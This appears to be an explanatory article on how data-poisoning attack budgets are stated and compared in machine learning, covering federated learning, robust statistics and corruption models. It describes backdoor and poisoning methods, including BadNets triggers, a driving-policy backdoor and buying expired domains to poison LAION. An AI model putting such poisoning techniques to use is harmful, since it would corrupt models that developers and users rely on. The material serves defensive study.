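# Attacker budgets in machine learning, stated as the fraction of poisoned data or malicious participants

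## Poisoned data, malicious participants and the attacker's budget

A machine learning model learns its behavior from training data, and developers often cannot vouch for all of that data. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means adding or changing training examples to alter the trained model. Researchers who design defenses against poisoning nearly always assume a limit on what the attacker controls, such as 1% of the training examples or 10 participants out of 100. This limit is called the attacker budget, and it can be a fraction, a number, a sum of money or a period of time. Any guarantee for a defense covers only attackers who stay within the budget, so readers need to know the budget to judge the guarantee.

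### Two settings

In one setting, a developer collects training data from people it does not know. Datasets once held thousands of examples that somebody had checked, but the largest now hold billions that programs gather from the web, too many for anyone to check individually. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes one resulting weakness. LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images, is distributed as a list of web addresses, so whoever trains on it has to download the images. When a domain on the list expires, anyone who buys it can choose which images later downloads fetch from it. The researchers calculated that they could have bought control of 0.01% of the images for $60.

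Users supply training data too. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that an attacker can get data into a system that learns from its users simply by opening an account. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists real attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with Twitter users, and on Gmail's spam filter, which attackers in several campaigns tried to mislead by sending millions of emails. Attackers could influence both systems because the systems kept learning from new input after release.

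The other setting is federated learning, in which many participants train one model together without sharing their data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri among the products that use it. In each round of training, a server sends the current model to some of the participants. Each one trains the model further on its own data and returns only its update, the difference between the new model and the old. The server combines the updates using an aggregation rule, in practice a plain average, and applies the result to the model. The participants may be thousands or even billions of phones, or a few dozen banks or hospitals.

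The server never sees the data behind an update, so it cannot check whether the participant computed the update honestly. An attacker can put bad data on a phone and let the phone's software compute a bad update from it. An attacker who breaks into the software can skip the training and send any numbers. Researchers call a participant under this kind of control Byzantine, a term from distributed computing, and they define it broadly. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* by Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), Byzantine machines may send any message, know the whole system and the learning algorithm, and collude with each other.

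### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want the whole model to work badly. Vassilev and colleagues cite a 2008 attack on a spam filter, in which poisoned training emails made the filter flag more legitimate mail as spam. They consider such attacks usually detectable, because accuracy and similar measures fall sharply. Shejwalkar and colleagues are less confident about detection in federated learning. They describe a model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack but reaches only 78% to 82% with one. The operator has never seen the clean model, so they will assume the lower figure is the best achievable. The two views are compatible, because an operator can see a sudden drop in accuracy but has no reason to suspect a shortfall that was there from the start.

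Other attackers target one input or a few and prefer to leave other predictions unchanged. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a social network that learns which posts to recommend from likes, shares and comments. A business or political group fakes interactions so that only certain users see more of its content. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) adopts the strict version of targeted poisoning, in which the attacker picks a single test input and a wrong answer for it and tries to keep every other prediction intact, so a check on average accuracy will not reveal the error.

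A backdoor is behavior that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The classic demonstration is *BadNets* (2017), in which researchers trained traffic-sign detectors to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a small mark about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned detectors misread more than 90% of the stop signs with the trigger, but they did about as well as an ordinary detector on clean images, so they would have passed a normal validation test. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector labeled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Unlike other kinds of poisoning, a backdoor requires the attacker not only to reach the training data but also to put the trigger in front of the model later.

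How much data an attacker must poison depends heavily on its goal. Carlini and colleagues cite work in which poisoning 0.001% of an unvetted dataset was enough to cause a targeted error or plant a backdoor. Attacks on overall accuracy tend to require more. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker who only mislabels examples may need to mislabel a large percentage of the training set to lower overall accuracy, and in federated learning such attacks usually require a large percentage of the participants. A budget of 0.1% can therefore be more than enough for a backdoor but far too small to reduce overall accuracy.

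### The threat model, and where the budget enters

Security researchers use a threat model to state their assumptions about what an attacker wants, what it knows, what it can change, and how much of it can be changed. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts attacks by goal, knowledge and capability, and includes the share of training data the attacker manipulates under capability. It helps to distinguish that share from the kinds of change the attacker may make, because a defense can tolerate a large share of data changed in one way but only a very small share changed in another.

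Most of the theory makes pessimistic assumptions about what the attacker knows. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its parameters at every step of training. Few real attackers know so much. Steinhardt and colleagues defend this kind of assumption by arguing that relying on secrecy is poor security practice and that a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details anyway. A guarantee that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one who knows less but has the same powers and budget.

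Threat models also differ in what the attacker can change. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) separates attackers who can alter only the labels of examples (the answers the model should learn), those who can alter only the inputs, and those who can alter both. Some threat models let the attacker change existing examples, while others only let the attacker add new ones.

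Then comes the budget, which puts a number on all this. Four published threat models show how differently researchers fill in the same form.

| Work | Goal | Knowledge | Permitted changes | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Raise the error across all inputs | The clean data and the defense | Add examples, leave existing ones alone | A fraction ε, relative to the clean data |
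| Yin and colleagues | Anything | The whole system | Send any message to the server | A fraction α of the machines |
| Carlini and colleagues | Wrong outputs for some chosen input | The public list of web addresses | Replace the content at an address, but not its caption | A small number of addresses |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) | Make a model repeat certain claims, or make it worse | Public tools for filtering web data | Put content on the web | No control over which pages enter the dataset |

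The attacker in the last row can count the pages it writes, but it can't know in advance what share of the training set they will make up, because chance determines whether a crawler collects them and a filter keeps them. Time can also limit an attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that Wikipedia's volunteers revert vandalism within minutes on average, so an attacker who wants a false edit in a training set has only those minutes to get it into the snapshot that dataset builders download.

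In many defenses, the budget is also an input to the algorithm. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), the server groups the machines into batches, averages each batch and then takes a kind of median of the averages. The server chooses the number of batches from an upper bound on the number of Byzantine machines, which the method assumes is known before training starts. With a single batch, the method reduces to ordinary averaging.

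### The form of a guarantee

Under a guarantee against poisoning, the error is at most E if the attacker controls at most f of the n inputs, which may be training examples or participants' updates. This bound must hold whichever inputs the attacker controls and whatever permitted changes it makes to them. A guarantee is therefore much stronger than a good test result. Steinhardt and colleagues observe that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defense that has survived every known attack may still fail against a new one.

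*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* names sensors as a source of training data that attackers can compromise. For example, suppose ten thermometers in a room at 20 degrees report 19.6, 19.7, 19.8, 19.9, 20.0, 20.0, 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4. A server can combine these into a single temperature using the mean, which is their sum divided by ten, or the median, which is halfway between the fifth and sixth readings in sorted order. Both give exactly 20.0.

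Now an attacker takes over some of the thermometers and makes each one report 1,000 degrees. The attacker starts with those that gave the lowest readings, because this raises the median as much as possible.

| Thermometers under the attacker's control | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 118.0 | 20.05 |
| 4 | 412.1 | 20.35 |
| 6 | 608.1 | 1,000 |

The mean has no error bound E, even at f = 1, because an attacker who controls one reading can report a temperature high enough to exceed any bound. Yin and colleagues state the same fact for federated learning, where a single Byzantine machine can skew a naive average of the updates arbitrarily far.

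Four false readings have moved the median by about a third of a degree, and they cannot move it much further. At least one of the five lowest readings must be honest, so the fifth-lowest is no lower than the lowest honest reading. At least one of the five highest must also be honest, so the sixth-lowest is no higher than the highest honest reading. The median lies between the fifth-lowest and sixth-lowest, so it falls within the range of the honest readings, which in this room are all within 0.4 degrees of the truth. The median's error is therefore guaranteed to be at most 0.4 degrees if the attacker controls at most 4 of the 10 thermometers.

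At six, the fifth and sixth readings both belong to the attacker, and the median is whatever the attacker likes. Five would have done, since the median would then lie halfway between an honest reading and a false one. (Statisticians have a name for the smallest corrupted share that can push an estimate arbitrarily far off, the breakdown point.)

The server should throw out any report of 1,000 degrees, but the attacker can report 25 instead. If six thermometers report 25 degrees, the median is 25, and the four honest ones look like the faulty minority. Yin and colleagues warn that Byzantine messages with moderate values are hard to detect and can still do significant damage.

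The guarantee no longer applies once the attacker exceeds f, but the median may still be accurate. Suppose the attacker controls six thermometers and uses them badly, making three read 1,000 degrees and three read minus 1,000. The false readings fall at opposite ends of the sorted list and the honest ones stay in the middle, so the median stays close to the true temperature. Without the guarantee, the outcome depends on how skillfully the attacker chooses the false readings.

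For the same reason, a method without any guarantee can still do well in a test. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran federated learning with the plain average on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, and let 0.1% of participants train on poisoned data. Accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. They take this as evidence that the average is much safer in practice than the theory suggests, which is true for attackers that small and the kinds of attack they tried. The result does not give an E for every attack at 0.1%.

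E matters as much as f. Yin and colleagues mention a server that ignores all messages and always outputs zero. This server is useless, even though no number of malicious participants can affect it.

A claim of robustness to poisoning is therefore incomplete without f or the fraction used in its place. Steinhardt and colleagues tested a defense that removes outliers before training a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When the poisoned examples added by the attacker amounted to at most 5% of the clean data, the researchers could certify, under their assumptions, that the classifier would remain accurate. At 30%, they found an attack that corrupted the outlier removal itself and raised the test error to 40%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

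## What the fraction is a fraction of

The 30% in Steinhardt and colleagues' test is relative to the clean data. Their attacker could add 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, so poisoned examples made up at most 30 in 130, or 23%, of the training set. A reader who mistakes the 30% for a share of the whole training set might wrongly conclude that the attack is too large for a defense that tolerates 25% poisoned data.

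The corrupted fraction, usually written ε, is the number of corrupted inputs divided by the total number of inputs, including the corrupted ones. This definition does not specify what counts as one input or which inputs belong in the total.

### Adding and replacing

Suppose a dataset holds m honest examples. If an attacker adds k poisoned examples, the poisoned fraction is ε = k/(m + k), so reaching a given ε takes εm/(1 − ε) added examples. If the attacker instead overwrites k of the m examples, the total stays at m and ε = k/m.

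| Corrupted fraction wanted | Additions to 100 honest examples | Replacements among 100 honest examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 10 |
| 30% | 43 | 30 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 90% | 900 | 90 |

An attacker who adds examples needs more of them than one who replaces existing examples, because each addition also enlarges the total. The difference grows with the target fraction, but it hardly matters at small fractions. An attacker who wants 1% of a dataset with 100,000 honest examples needs 1,000 replacements or 1,011 additions.

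In the earlier example of ten thermometers, an attacker can make the median useless by taking over five of them or by adding ten more. The attacker controls half the thermometers in both cases, but addition requires twice as many malicious ones as replacement. In federated learning, an attacker can replace honest participants by breaking into their phones, or add malicious ones by registering fake participants (a Sybil attack).

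### Documents, tokens and classes

A developer can measure a text dataset in at least two natural units, documents and tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model processes. Suppose 100 documents in a training set of one million documents and one billion tokens come from an attacker. The attacker has 0.01% of the documents, however long they are, but its share of the tokens is 0.1% if each of its documents is 10,000 tokens long and 0.001% if each is 100 tokens long.

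The total can also be the whole dataset or only one class of it. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta et al., 2025) studied models that learned to drive in a simple racing game by imitating an expert program's recorded decisions. The training data were images of the track, each labeled with the action the program had chosen from five options. The attack placed a small visual trigger on 5% of the images labeled "gas" and left the labels unchanged. Images labeled "gas" made up about 46% of the data, so the poisoned images were 2.31% of the whole dataset.

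This was enough for nearly full control. In one set of runs, the trained model chose "gas" about 100% of the time when the trigger was in view. In another set, the rate was 96.45%, compared with 30.80% for the version without a trigger patch. The average driving score fell only slightly, from 841 to 839.

A defense that examines each action's images separately would have to handle a corrupted fraction of 5% among the "gas" images, while a defense that treats the dataset as one pool would have to handle 2.31%. The gap is wider for rarer classes. In a dataset with ten equally large classes, 5% of one class is 0.5% of the whole. An attacker who poisons only one class also cannot corrupt more of the dataset than that class's share. When Kalra and colleagues poisoned every "gas" image, they had poisoned less than half of the dataset. Ordinary driving did not get worse until they had poisoned 70%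 to 80% of the "gas" images, or roughly 32% to 37% of all images.

Their attacker also had a budget of 100 moments at which it could show the trigger to the finished model. Showing it at random moments lowered the average score from 833 to 795. When the attacker chose moments at which the model was confident of a different action, the score fell to about −4,700. A backdoor's share of the training data therefore doesn't by itself determine how much harm it can do.

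### Registered participants and sampled participants

In federated learning with phones, the server draws a small sample of registered participants in each round, and the aggregation rule receives updates only from that sample. If a rule tolerates malicious updates up to just under one half, that limit applies to the sample, which can exceed it even when only a small share of registered participants is malicious.

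Say 10% of a very large population is malicious and the server draws ten participants at random. The chance that exactly five of them are malicious is 252 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or 0.149%, where 252 is the number of ways to choose five from ten. Adding the chances of six or more gives 0.163%. If training lasts 1,000 rounds and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one round in which half or more of the participants are malicious is 1 − (1 − 0.00163)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 80%.

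*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) gives general formulas for this calculation and an exact version for small populations, in which each malicious participant the server draws leaves fewer to draw. With 10 malicious participants out of 100, the figures fall to 0.067% per round and 49% over 1,000 rounds.

Larger samples reduce the risk very quickly:

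| Participants per round | Chance per round, 10% malicious | Chance over 1,000 rounds, 10% malicious | Chance over 1,000 rounds, 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.0007% | 0.7% | 93% |
| 30 | under 0.00001% | under 0.01% | 21% |

*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) warns that a malicious majority can destroy training in a single round. Maric and Abbas point out that the guarantee lapses in such a round but the model need not fail, since the outcome also depends on the attack and the honest updates. The 80% is therefore the chance of losing the guarantee at least once, which is an upper limit on the chance of failure from this cause.

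The main published analysis of sampling under Byzantine attack is Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. They derived a sample size that is large enough to keep malicious participants below half in every round with a chosen probability p. For T rounds and a malicious share q of all registered participants, the server needs

ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D + 2 participants per round, where D = −½ ln(4q(1 − q)),

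with the first term rounded up. D measures how far q is from one half. At q = 10% it is 0.51, so 1,000 rounds at 99% probability require 28 participants. The requirement is 60 at q = 20%, 150 at 30% and 634 at 40%. These numbers are on the safe side. According to the table above, 20 participants already keep the risk below 1% when 10% are malicious.

The population size does not appear in this formula, so 28 participants per round are enough whether a thousand phones are registered or a billion. The number of rounds appears only inside a logarithm, so a million rounds would require just 41 participants per round.

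Allouah and colleagues also trained an image classifier with 150 participants, 30 of them malicious, and found that training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 participants per round. In another test, 15 of the 150 were malicious and the server drew 26 per round, the number their formula gives for 500 rounds at 99% probability. They set the aggregation rule to tolerate 11 malicious updates out of 26, or 42%, although only 10% of the population was malicious. Tolerating a larger share raises the error bound they proved. Drawing more participants per round lets the server assume a lower share, but the benefit eventually levels off.

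The server can also make the whole population the denominator again. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) proposes a method in which the server stores the latest contribution from every participant and combines the stored contributions with the new ones in each round. The aggregation rule then always works on the whole population, in which malicious participants are a minority. With 20% of participants malicious and 10% taking part in each round, this method reached the best accuracy in the paper's tests, while existing methods failed. The method relies on old contributions still being roughly right. Allouah and colleagues doubt that methods using participants' past updates are practical at scale, because in a very large population each participant may take part in only a few rounds.

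Many published attacks need much more than a single bad round, because they assume a fixed number of malicious participants in every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that real servers draw participants at random. They calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of 100 registered participants to have a 99% chance of getting at least 4 malicious participants among the 10 drawn in a given round. (The exact figure is 69, since a server does not draw the same participant twice in a round.) An experiment with "40% malicious" in every round can thus correspond to an attacker who controls about 70% of the population.

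Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the sample size made no noticeable difference to most attacks when 1% of participants were malicious. This fits the arithmetic. A larger sample protects a median by making a half-malicious round less likely, but at 1% such a round is already extremely unlikely with ten participants. The exception was an attacker who sends arbitrary updates to a server that uses the plain average. One malicious participant is enough to ruin that average, and the chance of drawing at least one rises from 10% with ten participants to 39% with fifty.

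All of this assumes that malicious participants are no more likely to take part than honest ones. Honest phones drop out when the battery is low or the connection is poor, but an attacker can keep its own devices available. If *f* malicious participants take part *a* times as often as *h* honest ones, their expected share of a round is *af*/(*af* + *h*), which is equivalent to a formula that Maric and Abbas give. If 10% of participants are malicious, their expected share is 25% when they take part three times as often as honest ones, and 50% when they take part nine times as often.

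### Heads and influence

Participants in the same round may also have unequal influence. Chen and colleagues describe the standard aggregation rule, in which the server weights each update by the number of training examples used to compute it. This makes sense if everyone is honest, because an update based on 1,000 examples is usually more reliable than one based on ten. However, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that participants report their own dataset sizes, which the server cannot effectively check.

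Suppose 99 honest participants hold 100 examples each and one malicious participant claims to hold 9,900. The honest total is also 9,900, so the attacker is 1% of the participants but has half of the weight. A defense that tolerates 10% malicious participants guarantees no protection here if it assumes that all participants count equally.

For participants with unequal amounts of data, *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2023) defines ε as whichever is larger, the malicious participants' share of all participants or their share of the training examples. In the example above, ε would be 50% if the server believed the claim. The share of participants still matters because the paper's rule lets updates based on few examples differ more from the rest, since honest updates of that kind are noisier. Many malicious participants could exploit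 this leeway even if they held little data in total.

The size of an update has a similar effect under a plain average. If one participant in a hundred sends an update 99 times as large as each of the others, it contributes as much as the other 99 combined. As in the thermometer example, a median gives no such advantage as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the inputs.

A server can cap both kinds of influence, which makes the fraction of participants who are malicious a much better guide to the attacker's influence. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm bounding, in which the server shrinks any update longer than a set length τ down to τ and then averages the updates. Ten malicious participants out of 100 can then contribute at most τ/10 to the average. With up to 1% of participants malicious, norm bounding kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point on all three of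 their datasets. They also recommend limiting how much data each participant may contribute, as a simple defense against attackers who can poison data but cannot alter updates directly.

### Stating a budget in full

A complete budget specifies the unit, the total that the attacker's share is measured against, and whether the attacker adds inputs or replaces them. In federated learning it must also specify how the server draws participants, for how many rounds, and how much each update can count. Without these details, two budgets with the same percentage may not be comparable.

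| Short form | Full form |
|---|---|
| 30% poisoned (Steinhardt and colleagues) | The attacker adds 30 examples for every 100 clean ones, which makes 23% of the training set |
| 5% poisoned (Kalra and colleagues) | The attacker alters 5% of the images labeled "gas", which are 2.31% of all images, and may later show the trigger at 100 moments |
| 10% malicious (the sampling example) | The attacker controls 10% of a very large registered population. The server draws ten participants uniformly at random in each of 1,000 rounds and gives every update equal weight. The malicious share stays below half in every round with a probability of only about 20% |

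## What the attacker may do with its share

Two attackers who each control 10% of a training set can do very different amounts of damage. One may only be able to add examples, without seeing the rest of the data, while the other can read the whole dataset and overwrite whichever 10% it chooses. Researchers call a precise description of such powers a corruption model. A guarantee proved under one corruption model may not hold under one that gives the attacker more power.

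### From Huber to Byzantine

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the weakest of the main models in 1964. Each example comes from the honest distribution D with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from a distribution Q that the attacker chooses. According to *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023), the attacker may know D and the algorithm when it chooses Q. But it never sees the actual data, and it cannot pick out honest examples to remove.

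Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, and Michael Kearns and Ming Li later analyzed it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines it by flipping a coin for each example. The coin comes up heads with probability ε, and on heads the attacker replaces the example with anything it likes, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. Researchers count malicious noise among the models in which the attacker only adds data, even though it replaces examples here, because the coin chooses which ones are replaced and the rest are still a fair sample of the honest data.

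In nasty noise, which Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz defined in 2002, the attacker sees all n examples before choosing which to replace. The number it may replace is still random, distributed like the number of heads in n coin flips. In strong contamination, the limit is fixed. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines it as an attacker inspecting the data and replacing up to εn examples with arbitrary ones.

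Byzantine participants in federated learning have the most freedom. They can send a new message in every round, chosen to suit the current model and the honest updates, whereas a poisoned dataset stays as the attacker left it. Such a participant can also imitate one with poisoned data by sending exactly the update that data would have produced.

| Model | Who selects the examples | How many | What the attacker sees first |
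|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | Chance | Random, εn on average | None of the data |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Random, εn on average | The examples so far |
| Nasty noise | The attacker | Random, εn on average | All the data |
| Strong contamination | The attacker | At most εn | All the data |
| Byzantine participants | The attacker controls f participants | At most f of n in each round | The whole system, in every round |

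In the first four rows, each attacker can do everything the attacker in the row above can, apart from the small difference between a random and a fixed number of poisoned examples. In the last row, the attacker's share is a fraction of the participants instead of the examples.

### Why replacing is stronger

The effect on the median shows how much an attacker gains from being able to remove honest data. For example, an attacker might control 10% of 100 values drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has a median of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

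If the attacker can only add values, the dataset holds 90 honest values and 10 false ones, and the attacker makes the false ones very high. The honest values then fill the first 90 places in sorted order. The median lies between the 50th and 51st values, so 50 of the 90 honest values, or 55.6%, are below it. In a standard normal distribution, 55.6% of values lie below 0.14, so the median typically moves from 0 to about 0.14.

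An attacker that can replace values starts with 100 honest ones, deletes the ten lowest and inserts ten very high ones. The values that were 60th and 61st are now 50th and 51st, so the median has moved to about 0.25, the point below which 60% of honest values lie. Deleting any other ten values below the median would have had the same effect.

In general, adding moves the median to the honest quantile 0.5/(1 − ε), and replacing moves it to 0.5 + ε.

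| Corrupted fraction | Shift if the attacker adds | Shift if the attacker replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 50% | Unlimited | Unlimited |

When the corrupted fraction is small, replacing honest values moves the median about twice as far as adding new ones. Replacing a low value with a high one removes one value below the median and adds one above it, which has about the same effect as adding two high values. To match ten such replacements among 100 honest values, the attacker would have to add 20 high values, making the corrupted fraction 16.7%.

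Blanc and colleagues prove a similar factor of two for a broad family of learning algorithms that ignore contradictory examples. The output of these algorithms does not change when the same input is added twice with opposite labels. An attacker who can only add examples can therefore cancel an honest one by adding the same input with the opposite label, and then add the example it wants, so each replacement takes two additions. If an efficient algorithm of this kind withstands malicious noise at rate η, it can be turned into one that withstands nasty noise at any rate below η/2.

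Other algorithms can do much worse. For any ratio, even a million to one, Blanc and colleagues construct a learning task in which the tolerable noise rate is that many times higher when the attacker can only add examples than when it can replace them. Some of the examples in this task each give one bit of an encoded secret key, which the learner needs in order to predict the rest. If an attacker who can only add examples contradicts one of these bits, the learner sees both versions and treats the bit as missing. The code still lets the learner narrow the key down to a short list and test each candidate. But the encoded key contains few 1s, so an attacker who can replace examples can turn them all into 0s, and the learner sees the same zeros whatever the key was. If a standard assumption of cryptography is true, no efficient algorithm then reaches even 51% accuracy.

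The paper describes this task as artificial, and the gap depends on two conditions. First, the learner has limited computing time, since an exhaustive search can achieve an error proportional to η under either kind of noise. Second, the honest inputs come from one fixed distribution. An algorithm that works for every input distribution can already cope with the removal of honest examples, because removing them only changes the distribution. Blanc and colleagues show that, in that setting, efficient algorithms can tolerate the same rate of both kinds of noise.

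The error that a learner can guarantee depends on the type of noise as well as its rate. At a rate of 10%, the lowest error that a deterministic learner can generally guarantee is 11.1% under malicious noise and 20% under nasty noise.

### A random or a fixed number

*Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that Huber's model sets the expected number of corruptions but does not cap the actual number. In a small dataset, the actual number can be well above the expected one. If each of 100 values has a 10% chance of being false, about 42% of datasets will have more than ten false values and about 7% will have at least 15. Fifteen high values among 85 honest ones would move the median by 0.22, compared with 0.14 for ten among 90.

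The difference between a fixed cap and random corruption shrinks as the dataset grows. If each of a million examples has a 10% chance of being corrupted, the number of corruptions has a standard deviation of 300, or 0.03% of the data. A defense that tolerates slightly more than 10% under a fixed cap will therefore almost certainly tolerate random corruption at 10%.

In nasty noise, the attacker also has some control over the random number of corruptions. This number must follow the coin-flip distribution overall, but it may depend on the honest sample, so the attacker can make more corruptions in the datasets where they do the most harm and fewer in the rest. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) uses the same rule for an attacker who corrupts unlabeled data.

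### Choosing before or after seeing the data

*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) lists two advantages the attacker has under strong contamination but not under Huber's model. It can remove examples as well as add them, and it can look at the data before deciding what to change. The attack on the median needs only the ability to remove examples. An attacker could decide in advance, without seeing the data, to replace every value below −1.28 with a very high one. This changes 10% of the values on average and moves the median by about 0.25.

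An attacker limited by total variation distance may replace the data distribution D with any distribution within distance ε of it, but must do so before sampling begins. This distance measures how much probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Diakonikolas and Kane rank this attacker as strictly stronger than Huber's and weaker than the strong contamination attacker.

For other tasks, seeing the data helps the attacker much more. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, consider an algorithm that estimates how many of m possible values are in use, when all values in use are equally likely. The attacker can only delete examples. If it must choose in advance which values to delete, about √m examples are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms, but if it sees the data first, the algorithm needs about m. With a million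 possible values, that is roughly a thousand examples compared with a million. The algorithm can estimate the number of values from how often they repeat in a small sample, but an attacker who sees the sample can delete the repeats.

Canonne and colleagues studied tests of the mean of normally distributed data when the attacker can only add examples. For some versions of the problem, n examples are enough for the test if the attacker makes its additions without seeing the honest data, but about n^(4/3) are necessary if it sees that data first. If n is 1,000, the requirement rises to about 10,000.

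Blanc and Valiant's main result is that extra data can always make up for the advantage an attacker gains by seeing the data before corrupting it. Suppose an algorithm needs n examples and withstands an attacker that must choose its attack in advance. The defender collects a much larger dataset, lets the attacker see and corrupt the same fraction of it, and runs the algorithm on n examples drawn from it at random. The attacker doesn't know which examples will be drawn, so it can't tailor the corruption to them. Blanc and Valiant prove that, whatever the attacker does, the drawn examples will look almost exactly as if it had chosen at random among attacks it could have planned in advance. An algorithm that withstands each of those attacks also withstands a random choice among them.

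Blanc and Valiant's proof requires an amount of data that grows with the fourth power of n. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 examples, that is on the order of a trillion, before other factors. Few developers could collect that much data and then discard nearly all of it, although Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners try subsampling when they are unsure which model fits their case. They also conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness. This supports the usual pessimistic assumption that the attacker knows the data, at least for defenders who can collect the larger sample.

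### Limits on content

All the attackers so far could put anything into the examples they controlled. Many threat models also restrict what the attacker can change. In a task with two classes, an attacker limited to labels, such as a user who marks spam as legitimate mail, can change each example in only one way, by flipping its label.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, write out two versions of a budget with and without such limits. In the bounded version, the attacker may change the inputs of a set number of examples by up to a set distance, and may also change a set number of labels, which can belong to different examples. In the unbounded version, it may replace a set number of examples outright. Certificates exist for both versions, but a certificate for the first gives no protection against the second. (They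 write ε for the distance, so an ε in a paper on poisoning is not always a fraction.)

The meaning of a distance limit also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a handwritten digit is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the attacker may change the image by up to 0.1. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can change all 784 pixels by 0.1. The straight-line distance between the original and changed images is then 2.8, which is 28 times what a straight-line limit of 0.1 would allow.

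Other threat models require the poisoned examples to pass human inspection. No formula captures what a person would notice, so a proof must substitute something measurable, such as a small distance. The substitute is imperfect because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values, though hardly anyone would object to the result. Whether an example passes also depends on what the inspector checks. In Kalra and colleagues' driving attack, the poisoned images kept their original labels, so a reviewer who looked only for wrong labels would have approved them all.

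An attacker model described as "strong" may still limit what the attacker can change. Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *A Sample Efficient Alternating Minimization-Based Algorithm for Robust Phase Retrieval*, study how to recover a signal from measurements that record only its intensity. In their "strong corruption model", the attacker has full knowledge of the measurements and the method but can change only the recorded intensities. Their main guarantee also relies on a subroutine that solves a difficult optimization problem. They show how to build an efficient subroutine only for corruptions that do not depend on the inputs, so the guarantee for the complete efficient method covers a weaker attacker than the model's name suggests.

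### Two defenses that both tolerate 10%

Suppose one defense tolerates 10% nasty noise and another tolerates 10% malicious noise. The first guarantee also covers 10% malicious noise, since a nasty attacker can do everything a malicious one can. The second defense is guaranteed to tolerate just under 5% nasty noise if its algorithm ignores contradictory examples, and possibly far less if it doesn't. If one guarantee covers only label changes and another covers only small changes to inputs, neither covers the other's attackers, so a reader cannot rank the two defenses by their percentages.

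The ranking of defenses can reverse when the attacker's powers change. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with ten participants, one of which had false labels but computed its updates honestly from them. One attack changed each label b to 9 − b, and another replaced each label with the one that had the lowest probability under the current model.

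When the researchers spread the data evenly, the plain mean did noticeably worse than the robust aggregation rules on a simple digit classifier. When each participant held images of only one class, every rule lost accuracy, but the mean did best in all their tests. Robust rules limit the influence of updates that differ from the rest. With one class per participant, honest updates differ so much that these rules lose useful information along with the poison. False labels can distort an honestly computed update by only a limited amount, and the mean gives that update just a tenth of the weight.

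One Byzantine participant among ten is 10% of the group, but it could ruin the mean by itself. The results of Peng and colleagues therefore support using the mean only when participants hold very different data and their software can be trusted to compute the updates correctly.

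## Why every guarantee needs a bound on the attacker

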